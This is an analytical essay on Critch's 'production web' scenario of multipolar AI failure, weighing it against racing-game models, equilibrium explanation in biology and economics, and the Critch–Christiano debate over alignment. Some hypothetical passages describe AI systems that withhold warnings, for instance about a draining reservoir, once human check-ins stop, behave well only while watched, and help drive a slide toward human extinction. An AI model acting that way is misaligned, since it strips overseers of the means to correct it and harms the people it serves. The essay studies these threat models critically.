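A deeper mismatch is that the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* suffer because they need human customers, while the automated companies in the production web stop needing them because they buy from one another. Once workers' spending no longer matters to the companies, *ℓ* falls to zero and every firm automates without regretting it, as a monopolist would. The companies are then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and only the externality is left.

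In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger calls existential risk an externality and existential safety a common good. He imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Krueger says he would like to think he would refuse, but that if such systems exist, we will probably all die very quickly.

Suppose that a launch earns its developer a billion dollars but carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and that each of eight billion people would want ten dollars to accept that risk. The developer bears only ten dollars of the cost, so it profits greatly from launching even though the total cost to everyone is 80 billion dollars. It would take about 693,000 independent launches of this kind to bring the chance of extinction to one half, so Krueger's conclusion that people would die very quickly needs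 either a great many launches or a much larger risk in each.

The argument is limited because the developer is also one of the eight billion people at risk. Someone who dumps waste in a river can live upstream, but a developer would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and would not accept ten dollars for a one-in-two chance of dying. The externality is therefore most dangerous while each company adds only a little risk. It gives much less reason to expect that owners would continue once they could see extinction coming. Critch's story works only if they don't see it coming, or see it only when they can no longer act.

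### Races that cost safety

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch himself supplied some of the best evidence for the charge that RAAPs are redundant. For one RAAP, the lowering of safety standards among AI companies, he cites a game-theoretic model solved for its Nash equilibrium.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the report version of that model, describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.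 At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, the equilibrium is easy to derive. Suppose that a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has now added a risk of *ε*. Cutting further stops being worthwhile when the two effects balance, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives

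*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that number is above 1. Here are the resulting chances of disaster for *μ* = 1, together with those for the case in which every team knows every capability.

| Teams | *e* = 1, no capabilities known | *e* = 1, all known | *e* = 0.5, no capabilities known | *e* = 0.5, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

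Danger rises with the number of teams in every column, and it also rises with enmity. More knowledge about capabilities increases the danger too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.8 over the second team permits a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 permits only 0.1.

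The concept of a RAAP would not have led anyone to this result about knowledge, or to the formula. In the sense of deriving outcomes, the game explains far more than the concept does. The game also shows a limit to agent-agnosticism, because the teams are interchangeable before the draw, but afterwards the risk depends heavily on how far ahead the best team is.

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, but two recent models let firms watch each other and respond, with less gloomy results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing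 is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study. When it is high, the only one is "pacing", in which tied firms advance no faster than safety research. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

Suppose that the firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research, and that racing brings a constant yearly chance of disaster. The two firms together prefer pacing once that chance exceeds about 5 per cent a year. This is encouraging for cooperation but alarming for safety, because the firms would still prefer racing at a 4 per cent yearly chance of a real catastrophe, which few people outside them would accept. The threshold is so high because disaster in the model costs the firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold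 back if they took the losses to society into account.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, directly contradicts the ten-firm game about the value of converting one firm. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and once the risk is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. When each firm immediately sees what the other does, one can stop knowing that its rival will follow, which limits how far the technology goes. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who would never stop, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Information about a rival helps in this model because learning that it has stopped gives a firm a reason to stop too. It hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, where firms learn that a rival is close behind and so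 have a reason to hurry.

Whether converting one firm is useless therefore depends on whether racing is the best choice whatever the others do, or only if they race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is dominant for countries that want the most powerful AI first, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Their unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. But participants bore the danger of their own unsafe choices, so the experiment can't show how people behave when most of the harm falls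 on others.

Competition is a weaker explanation than it sounds, because the same two firms may race or hold back depending on the size of the risk, how fast news travels and how much they trust each other. If defenders of RAAPs say that the production web reaches the same end through many routes, they are in effect claiming that the real economy lies in the region where only racing is stable. Unlike Critch's stories, the models show how one could check that claim.

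These models still don't fully account for the production web, because they all assume that firms know their own objectives, whereas the production web involves opaque software pursuing objectives that it picked up in training. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue against simply relabelling the people in existing models as AI agents. They say that there is too little evidence about how AI agents behave, that nobody can be sure what such an agent is optimising, and that small differences between people and machines can grow large once many of them interact. They conclude that economists will probably need new methods. Their argument weakens the redundancy charge where it relies on such relabelling, but it does little to support RAAPs in particular, since Critch doesn't say how the software's objectives would affect its behaviour in a market either.

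Hadfield and Koh also see reasons why AI could make firms fewer and larger. Firms can usefully grow only so big because people communicate slowly and most dislike work. AI agents may have neither limitation. A more concentrated economy would weaken the trap in *The AI Layoff Trap*, because each firm would bear more of the damage it caused to its industry, but it would not help people whose losses don't affect any firm.

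### Slow firms and hostile customers

The models so far show the direction of competitive pressure. Whether that pressure could produce the production web within a few years, or at all, depends on its strength. The reviewer who found Critch's economy implausibly efficient pointed to both slow firms and hostile customers, which have very different effects.

Suppose the firms in the ten-firm game are merely slow to change, and each firm still using human review has a 10 per cent chance of dropping it in any year. On average, 41 per cent of the firms will have dropped it after five years, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. Slowness delays the result but doesn't change it, as Critch would expect of a robust process. The delay could still be valuable, because it gives governments time to introduce something like the tax.

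But if enough hostile customers refuse to deal with firms that run without human review, the gain from removing it might fall from 3 to, say, 0.5. That is less than the harm of 1 that a firm does to itself by doing so, so every firm keeps the review. More work on the scenarios might therefore not answer the reviewer's objection, and could just as well show that the process leads to a different outcome.

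### What does it cost to keep people?

Christiano's main objection was that preserving human values would take so few resources that doing so would hardly ever put anyone at a competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if one person saved 95 per cent of their income and spent the rest on living well, while everyone else saved and reinvested 99 per cent, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

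If growth is proportional to saving, even that is too pessimistic. Let *G* be the factor by which the whole economy grows and *g* the person's growth rate as a fraction of the average. The person's share is then multiplied by

*G*^(*g* − 1).

Here *g* is 95/99, or about 0.96, and *G* is 10,000. The share falls by about 31 per cent, but the person would be nearly 7,000 times richer than at the start.

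The formula is very sensitive to *g*, though, as the table makes plain.

| Growth rate compared with the average | Share left after 10,000-fold growth | Growth of the economy that halves the share |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (saving 95% against 99%) | 69% | about 28 million-fold |
| 90% | 40% | about 1,000-fold |
| 75% | 10% | 16-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 4-fold |

If human review halves a firm's growth rate, its share falls to 1 per cent of its starting level while the generous saver loses less than a third of its share. The economy grows 10,000-fold in that time, which takes about 310 years at 3 per cent a year but about 13 if the economy doubles every year.

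So Christiano and Critch could both be right about their own numbers. Christiano was counting what a firm gives up when it sets aside some of its output for people. Critch agreed that the cost of supporting humans is tiny in the long run, but he worried about the period when AI is taking over the economy, because firms that ignore human values might then quickly outcompete firms that don't. His example of the board and its check-ins is about the delay while people decide. Krueger is concerned with the same delay when he contrasts the milliseconds a machine may need with the weeks an organisation takes to discuss the machine's results.

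Unlike the first cost, the second grows as machines improve. Suppose that a firm needs ten days of machine work and ten days of human review to complete each round of business. It runs at half the speed of a rival without review. If better software cuts the machine work to one day, the firm needs eleven days per round and its rival needs one. If the firm responds by having people review only one round in a hundred, its average round takes 1.1 days, and it runs at 91 per cent of its rival's speed. If its growth rate is proportional to its speed, its share after 10,000-fold growth would be 43 per cent of what it was, which is a serious loss but far from ruin.

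Growth may not keep step with it, however. A company that builds power stations has to wait for concrete to set whether or not its directors have met. Where physical work sets the pace, review costs little, and where quick deals decide who gets the business, it may cost nearly everything. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement, and without one the strength of the pressure in the production web is unknown. (Christiano also disputed that a well-aligned system would need such constant checking, which makes part of this a disagreement about alignment.)

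A shrinking share does not by itself kill anyone, since a firm whose share falls to a hundredth of what it was is still a hundred times bigger if the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The loss becomes dangerous when people have to bid against machines for things in fixed supply, such as farmland and fresh water, because a buyer's share of total wealth determines how much of them it can get. This fits Critch's ending, in which those resources run out. Christiano replied that taxes already transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that low-tax countries would win out only very slowly. He expected the worst effects of competition to come from war or from a scramble for space without secure property rights.

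### Cultures A, A′ and B

When pressed to say where the advantage of ignoring human values would come from, Critch told another story, about two cultures, A and B, that both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ begins to put efficient business ahead of those values. The shift is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A′ comes to dominate A and makes it more productive, for instance by building fully automated companies. A starts to threaten B's position in the world, but by now A's leaders have little power to suppress A′, so B allows a similar subculture to grow. Critch's point was that the small advantages along the way add up.

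Christiano asked why A′ would win. People who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later, so valuing power for its own sake gives nobody an advantage. The arithmetic supports his objection. If A′ begins with one-hundredth of A's economy, it must grow about 50 per cent faster than the rest of A to catch up by the time the rest has grown 10,000-fold, and leaders would notice that difference unless they were very inattentive.

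Critch answered that A′ need not rely on its own growth. For people in B who invest to gain influence, the easiest way may be to fund A′-style businesses or copy them. A′ then spreads by converting others, which can be much faster than growing. Critch also credited Wei Dai with the idea that groups whose members all want the same thing may coordinate better than groups with mixed values. Christiano accepted that A′ would have an advantage once copying it had become the best way to gain influence, but he still wanted to know how A′ would reach that point.

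He also doubted that the companies in the production web would cooperate as Wei Dai's idea requires, since they compete for profit. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That is possible, but two companies that cared about human beings could make the same agreement.

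## Do equilibrium explanations already leave out who does what?

Each of Critch's versions of the production web ends the same way, whoever carries out the steps. He thought earlier writers on market forces had paid too little attention to how an outcome can stay the same when the agents change. But biologists and economists were explaining outcomes without saying who did what long before 2021, and philosophers were already arguing about how such explanations work.

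### Fisher's sex ratio

Many species have about as many males as females, and in 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher explained why without mentioning any particular animal. Suppose a generation has 400 males and 600 females, who together produce 1,200 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average three offspring and the females two. Parents who had sons therefore end up with more grandchildren than parents who had daughters, and if they pass on a tendency to have sons, that tendency spreads. Its advantage shrinks as the numbers even out and disappears at 500 of each sex, when males and females both average 2.4 offspring. If males outnumber females, the same reasoning favours daughters.

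Elliott Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) uses Fisher's argument to distinguish two ways of explaining an event. A causal explanation shows how the event actually came about, while an equilibrium explanation shows that it would have come about under any of many possible histories. For example, a biologist can explain why a seal population has equal numbers of males and females without knowing its sex ratio a thousand generations ago or which seals had sons.

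Like Fisher's argument about the sex ratio, versions 1a to 1c of Critch's production web have several histories and one ending. But Fisher's argument covers every starting ratio in which both sexes exist, and anyone can check each of its steps, while Critch only narrates three histories.

Fisher's argument also shows what would change the result. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, gives the general formula. If *C*₁ is the cost to a parent of raising a son and *C*₂ the cost of raising a daughter, the proportion of sons settles at

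*r* = *C*₂/(*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, half the young will be male. If a son takes twice as much as a daughter, only a third will be. According to *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, the argument also requires that animals mate at random and that pairs of parents differ in their mix of sons and daughters. We can use a model of this sort to predict what will happen if its conditions hold, but not to find out how often they hold in nature. A defender of RAAPs has to make a further claim about how often the relevant conditions hold in the actual economy.

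An explanation that leaves out the history can still make precise predictions. When male dung flies mate for longer, they fertilise more eggs, but with diminishing returns, and each male also spends 156 minutes per cycle searching for females and guarding them. From this, the biologist G. A. Parker calculated that the best mating time was 41 minutes. The flies he observed averaged 36 minutes. Critch's post contains no numerical prediction that could be checked in this way.

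### How much history can an explanation leave out?

Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* uses Sober's distinction between global and local equilibria. A system reaches a global equilibrium from any starting point, so an explanation can leave out where the system began. It reaches a local equilibrium only from some starting points, and an explanation has to specify which. Fisher's equilibrium is global except for what Pendergraft calls absorbing states, which the forces in the model can't move a population out of. A population with no males is in an absorbing state because nobody can produce sons, even though sons would be enormously valuable.

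Critch's stories show at most that the production web is a local equilibrium, because they all begin with competing companies and a powerful new algorithm that anyone can use. Human extinction is an absorbing state. Nothing needs to push the world back towards it after a disturbance, because no people are left to recover. So the permanence of extinction is not evidence of a control loop, which Critch needs only to explain how extinction comes about.

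Philosophers disagree about whether leaving out the actual history makes an explanation better or merely shorter. Michael Strevens thinks that a model in ecology or economics that treats its mechanisms as black boxes explains only partially until someone describes those mechanisms. He accepts that an equilibrium explanation carries some causal information. For example, if a ball lies at the bottom of a basin, we know that it started somewhere on the rim and rolled down by one of many paths. Rice replies that adding the ball's actual path would often make the explanation worse. A biologist who wants to know why equal sex ratios are so common needs something that thousands of species share, and the detailed history of one species would obscure it.

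Pendergraft agrees with Sober that an explanation need not name the processes that actually led to an event, and that more causal detail is not always better. But he argues that equilibrium explanations are still causal, because they describe the constraints a system must satisfy to reach its equilibrium.

Rice's defence of generality helps RAAPs less than it helps Fisher, who was explaining a pattern across thousands of species. Nobody has seen a production web, so generality here means only that the story would still hold if its details changed, which is the claim in dispute. Pendergraft's position suits Critch better, because it lets him leave out the companies' names as long as he supplies the constraints.

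### Some molecule or other

In 1990 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described what they called "program explanation". One of their examples is a closed flask that cracks because the water inside it is boiling. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke a bond. But the water's temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecule was practically certain to break one. The temperature ensures that a molecule breaks a bond but doesn't break it directly, roughly as a program ensures that a computer's electronics carry out a task.

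Critch makes a very similar point about competitive pressure. Competition explains both versions 1a and 1b if it ensures that one company or another will automate whatever is slowing business down. He draws the same practical lesson, that someone who has identified such a control loop can predict certain features of the future without knowing how they will come about.

Jackson and Pettit also saw no conflict between the two levels. In a later paper (1992) quoted by Rice, they say the higher-level explanation adds the information that the event would have happened even without its actual history. Someone who knew only which molecule broke the flask might think the flask would have survived without it. Critch made much the same point about thirty years later with a comparison to chemistry and biology.

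A program explanation works only if the higher-level property ensures the outcome. Temperature can do this in boiling water because there are so many molecules that one slow one makes no difference. But an industry may have six companies and one regulator, and if any one of them could have stopped the automation, competition did not ensure it. Program explanation therefore gives Critch's idea a respectable form, but whether competition plays the same role as temperature depends on how many companies there are and how little each one matters.

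### Lucky drivers and random shoppers

Economists had their own reasons for leaving out what individuals think. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms face too much uncertainty to maximise their profits in any meaningful sense, but that economists can still make useful predictions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing anything about the drivers. The survivors will look far-sighted, although they were only lucky, and if the petrol stations moved to another road, different drivers would look far-sighted instead.

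In Alchian's account, markets work in a similar way. Firms that lose money disappear, and other firms copy the survivors. This explanation is agent-agnostic and includes a control loop, and an economist published it seven decades before Critch's post. It is probably the best evidence for the charge that the RAAP concept restates economics.

Alchian's argument also has a limit that matters for the production web. A firm has to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. A company that keeps its human managers will last as long as it covers its costs, even if its automated rivals earn more. On Alchian's account, it fails only if competition pushes prices below those costs.

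Gary Becker made a related argument about customers in 1962. People buy less of a thing when its price rises, and economists usually derive this from the assumption that people choose sensibly. Becker showed that it also holds, on average, for people who choose at random. Suppose thousands of shoppers each have £12 to spend on bread and tea, which both cost £1 a unit. Each splits the money at random, with every split equally likely, so they buy 6 units of each on average. If the price of bread rises to £2, nobody can afford more than 6 loaves, and the average number of loaves bought falls to 3.

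Part of that fall occurs because the price rise has made the shoppers poorer. This effect can be removed by giving each of them £18, just enough to buy the old average basket of 6 loaves and 6 units of tea. They still buy only 4.5 loaves on average, along with 9 units of tea. The shoppers have no preferences, but the price limits what they can afford, so the average changes when the price does. Any one of them may well buy more bread than before, so the result depends on there being many shoppers.

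In a review of this research, Ladley says the market in Becker's model creates rationality at the level of the whole system. He adds that the approach made little further progress for a long time, because even a model without strategies was hard to analyse. That changed when economists could simulate individual traders on computers.

### Traders with zero intelligence

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, ran the most direct early test of whether traders matter. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. In some markets, the traders were a dozen graduate business students. In others, they were programs that called out random prices. One kind of program could name any price within a wide range. The other kind had a budget constraint, so a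 buyer never bid more than the item was worth to it and a seller never asked less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest gain possible. With the budget constraint, the random programs came close to 100 per cent. They concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or ability to learn.

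A market with four traders shows how much a budget constraint can raise efficiency. One buyer values an item at £100 and another at £40. One seller has a cost of £20 and another a cost of £80. The best result is for the £100 buyer to trade with the £20 seller, for a gain of £80, and for the others not to trade. Random pairs meet repeatedly, and a pair trades when the buyer's random bid is at least as high as the seller's random offer. If all prices from £0 to £100 are allowed, everyone eventually trades. The total gain is then £140 of value minus £100 of cost, or £40, so efficiency is 50 per cent. If buyers never bid above their values and sellers never ask below their costs, expected efficiency rises to 86 per cent. The two traders with the most to gain now have the widest range of prices they can agree on, so they are likely to trade with each other first.

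A bad outcome could likewise persist when the agents change. But it is debatable whether the experiment really removed the agents from the explanation. Gode and Sunder treat the budget constraint as a discipline that the market imposes, but in an ordinary shop, nothing stops a customer with enough cash from paying more for a coat than it is worth to her. Refusing to trade at a loss therefore takes some sense on the trader's part, and the programs without that constraint did worse. The experiment shows that the traders can be very stupid, but not that anything could replace them.

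Efficiency is also only one feature of a market. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten reported in 1997 that prices among budget-constrained random traders approach the equilibrium price only in some markets, chiefly those where supply and demand are roughly mirror images of each other. In other markets the average price can settle well away from equilibrium. Suppose five sellers each have an item that cost them £50, and three buyers each value one at £100. Shrewd sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to £50. Random buyers bid anything up to £100 and random sellers ask anything from £50 to £200, so they can trade only when both numbers fall between £50 and £100. If they split the difference, the average price is £75. All three buyers still get an item, so efficiency is 100 per cent, but the sellers keep about £25 per sale that would have gone to the buyers if the sellers had been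 shrewd. The kind of trader in this market therefore strongly affects how the gains are divided, even though the total stays the same.

A theorem that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter proved in 1975 supports some of this. It shows that random traders who accept no deal that harms them must eventually reach a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, provided that they can keep trading without limit and that the economy has no externalities. The production web does have externalities, because deals between companies use up other people's water and air. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that those people will be unharmed, even if every company refuses deals that harm itself.

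### Kalai's robust equilibria

Ehud Kalai's "Large Robust Games" (2004) defines "robust" formally. It covers games in which many players choose independently and simultaneously. A player's payoff may depend on its own type and choice, and on the proportions of other players of each type who make each choice, but not on which individuals they are. Payoffs must also change smoothly with these proportions. Kalai proved that every equilibrium of a large enough game of this kind is approximately robust to changes in how the game is played. Even if players could move one after another, watch each other or revise their choices, hardly anyone would gain much by departing from the original plan.

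The reason is that large crowds are predictable. Suppose each driver tosses a coin to choose between two otherwise identical roads, and the emptier road is faster. With ten drivers, there is a 34 per cent chance that seven or more take the same road, in which case some will wish they had seen the others' choices first. With 100 drivers, the chance that 70 or more take the same road is about 1 in 13,000, so seeing the others' choices would help very little.

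This is a precise version of Critch's claim that the order of events makes little difference. But Kalai's theorem would not cover many of the cases that worry Critch. If one company's release of a dangerous program is enough to harm everyone, a single player's action can change payoffs sharply, which violates the theorem's smoothness condition. The theorem also lets the order of moves change but keeps the types of player fixed, so it does not cover replacing greedy companies with generous ones. Finally, players may never reach an equilibrium that is robust in Kalai's sense, or may never return to it after a disturbance.

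### A state and the way to it

That last gap is common in economics. Dogra points out that before about 1945 economists used "equilibrium" to mean the resting point of a dynamic process, whereas now they usually mean that different people's beliefs and actions fit together. *Equilibrium and Explanation* lists three properties of an economic equilibrium, including stability, which means that the equilibrium is the outcome of some dynamic process. It adds that economists often play down stability because it is almost impossible to give a coherent account of it.

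One of Dogra's paradoxes, adapted to Critch's walkers, shows what can go wrong. Suppose each walker heads wherever the group is heading, and none of them knows where the restaurant is. It would be consistent for them all to walk straight to it, because each is following the group and the group is going the right way. But nothing could bring this state about, because the knowledge of the address would have no source.

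Dogra's remedy is what he calls a process model, in which each step follows from earlier ones and a particular agent makes each choice using only what it already knows. One of his examples is a monopolist that guesses how many customers it will have at each price, sets a price, observes its sales and revises its guess.

Process models state who chooses what, which is a problem for Critch because he wants a process that doesn't depend on particular agents. A process model can still meet this requirement if it assigns choices to roles. For example, "whichever company is slowest copies the fastest" is a definite step that any company can take.

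Models of a process can also explain things that an equilibrium condition gets wrong. In laboratory experiments, a legal limit on prices makes a difference even when it is above the equilibrium price. In theory it should not, because if the equilibrium price of a good is £50, nobody would charge more than £60 anyway. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) accounts for many of these discrepancies, though not all, with a simple dynamic model of random traders. The limit rules out the highest offers, and so it can affect which trades take place on the way to equilibrium. This is evidence that the process can explain more than the equilibrium does, but it comes from economists using a method that economists had already been using for a decade.

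### Do evolutionary models supply the control loop?

Critch presents the control loop as an important part of what he adds. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who introduced the idea of structural risk from AI, with a fairly agent-agnostic perspective, but he complains that they say little about the control loops that make RAAPs likely to exist and persist.

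The kind of equilibrium matters here. A Nash equilibrium need not contain a loop, and the game with ten firms and human review has none, but the equilibrium in Sober's example does. When males become scarce, parents who have more sons tend to have more grandchildren, so the sex ratio moves back toward equilibrium. Economists have borrowed this kind of model from biology and can use it to model a small production web.

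Suppose that a company run by people earns 4 in each round of business. An automated company earns 1, plus 10 times the fraction of companies that are automated, because it profits from fast deals with partners like itself. Each group's share of the market then grows or shrinks in proportion to what its companies earn. If *x* is the automated share in one round, the share in the next round is

*x*(1 + 10*x*) / [*x*(1 + 10*x*) + 4(1 − *x*)].

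The two kinds of company earn the same when *x* is 30 per cent. The table shows what happens to four markets that start above or below that point.

| Automated share at the start | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 77% | 95% |
| 35% | 42% | 58% | 82% |
| 25% | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |

A scandal might drive customers away from automated companies when they hold half of the market. If their share falls to 35 per cent, it recovers, but if it falls to 25 per cent, automation disappears. This result doesn't depend on which companies are involved, and none of them needs to plan anything. The model has a control loop and can be used to calculate exactly how large a disturbance the process can survive. It is also compatible with Gilbert's view that early events decide the outcome, since the outcome depends on whether the automated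 share starts above or below 30 per cent.

In this model, the same loop completes automation if its share starts above 30 per cent and eliminates it if the share starts below. Critch describes competitive pressure as keeping the world on track towards faster production, but here it can push either way. A government that wanted to prevent full automation would do best to act before automation reaches the 30 per cent threshold. The threshold depends on the numbers, which are invented. If an automated company earned 5 however its partners worked, there would be no threshold, and automation would spread from any starting share above zero.

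Evolutionary models already include the restoring process that a Nash equilibrium lacks, but they don't show that real markets contain it. Dogra describes the results of attempts to derive equilibrium from an explicit process as "fairly mixed", which is a reason for caution about assuming either that markets reach equilibrium or that the production web reaches its end.

These models also work best for large groups whose members multiply or die out, and only some of the roles in Critch's story fit that description. Companies do, because they go bankrupt or expand, but governments are few, rarely disappear, and can change the rules under which companies compete. For version 1c, an economist would have to join a model of selection among companies to a model of how countries respond when their neighbours loosen regulation, and show that the ending holds under changes to both. A researcher using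 Critch's concept would look for loops that run across companies, banks and governments. A model that covered only companies could show a strong loop and still get the ending wrong, because a government could reverse the loop by keeping the automated share below the threshold.

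## Would aligning each AI system with its owner prevent the failure?

Models of competition can explain why companies would hand their decisions to software, but not why software that works for a company's owners would go on to ruin those owners. That gap matters for the main claim about RAAPs, that engineers could not prevent some disasters by repairing AI systems one at a time.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, doubted that the production web was a disaster of this kind. In a comment under Critch's post, she argued that its management assistants and trading programs fail because they don't pursue the goals of the people who use and own them. On her reading, Critch had described ordinary misalignment happening in many companies at once.

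Kosoy thought that a world with many AI systems might need extra technical work. Systems loyal to different users might ruin something that all those users wanted to keep, and aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already released. But she found neither problem in the stories.

Critch asked whether she was inferring that the systems were misaligned from the ending or from particular decisions, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made any decision she named. This was a fair challenge. Another commenter thought that if the outcome is catastrophic, there must in some sense have been misalignment. On that view, "aligned systems don't cause catastrophes" is true by definition and doesn't help an engineer decide what to build. Sceptics complain that nobody can say what would count against a RAAP, but claims of misalignment can become just as hard to test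 unless people judge a system by what it knew and did before the ending.

### Why would a loyal company harm its owners?

Paul Christiano pointed out that an aligned company would also automate, join the network of fast trades and produce about as efficiently as it could. It would look the same as a company in the production web until it decided what to do with the proceeds. He asked when an aligned company would start using its resources against its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running short, he would expect aligned software to work as hard at securing them as Critch's companies work at building factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't simply explain to the board what was happening.

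Christiano found part of the answer in Critch's story, where Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business results. That sounded to Christiano like saying outright that the companies were misaligned. Critch replied that he would have said "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to use "misaligned".

Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, by exploiting a shareholder who is also a locked-in customer, or by destroying a rival that the shareholder also owns shares in. Suppose you own $10,000 of shares in a company worth $10 billion. If polluting your river adds $100 million to the company's value, your shares gain $100. If the pollution does you $500 worth of harm, you are $400 worse off, even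 though the company has done what people usually say it owes its shareholders.

So "aligned with its owner" may mean that a system pursues a higher share price or that it serves the person who holds the shares. A system of the first kind could do great damage without disobeying anyone. But Christiano could reply that such a system isn't aligned with shareholders, and that the remedy is to build the second kind. That is harder when a company has thousands of shareholders who want different things, and Kosoy listed balancing several users' goals as a separate technical problem. Still, shareholders would presumably agree that they want to stay alive, even if they disagree about other things.

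### The board that stopped checking

Critch answered this question most fully with the example of an automated chief executive whose board cancels its check-ins with it to keep up with rival companies. He called this software highly aligned because it was following the board's instruction to go faster. He attributed the harm to the boards' failure to agree to slow down together.

Christiano thought the software was misaligned, because keeping somebody happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what they want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back unless you check every day. He said alignment research is trying to prevent exactly the kind of system that behaves well only when people can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to their deaths.

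Critch and Christiano seem to have had different AI chief executives in mind. Suppose the software tells the board, "Without these meetings, you would disagree with one in twenty of my decisions." The board agrees to drop the meetings, and six months later the software closes a factory that the directors would have kept open. This is the kind of disagreement the board agreed to accept. Now suppose the software learns that the company's suppliers are draining the reservoir that the directors' city depends on, and it keeps quiet because nobody has scheduled a meeting. The board gave the same instruction in this case, but a warning would have taken only a minute. Critch's description fits the factory case, while Christiano's fits the reservoir case, which is much closer to how the production web ends.

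Critch expects the companies' machines to become misaligned gradually, because the companies can strike deals about simple objectives, such as producing more, but not about complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. Each board accepts the decline in its own company while wishing the others would stop. So on Critch's own account, the systems are badly misaligned by the time the water runs out. He attributes this to the boards' failure to agree, and therefore expects any repair to be temporary while the pressure to go faster continues. Christiano thinks a system that drifts as soon as people stop watching it was never properly aligned.

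One commenter suspected that the whole dispute depended on how hard the check-ins are. If one team can do a check-in in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If a check-in takes a significant share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description is much more accurate. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as the software grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a company that wanted to keep its customers.

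This diagnosis is useful because it replaces a dispute over a word with something people could measure. A company could record how many hours its reviewers spend on each new version of its management software, and how many decisions they overturn. A steep rise in hours from one version to the next would support Christiano, while companies dropping the reviews even though the hours stayed low would support Critch.

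Another commenter said Critch's approach makes most sense if people can live for a long time with software that honestly pursues a slightly wrong target, such as a complicated measure of profit, while institutions keep watch and limit competition. The commenter called this "Safety via Constant Vigilance". Christiano thought it was nearly always easier to fix the software. In April 2021 he published a failure story that the commenter read as a counterexample, since people in it do keep watch for a while before their oversight fails catastrophically.

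### 0.9999 to the millionth power

Critch thought part of the disagreement arose because Christiano treated alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch preferred to treat it as a quantity, because he expected researchers to find ways to increase it but not to guarantee it. He thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1. Although 1 multiplied by itself is always 1, multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

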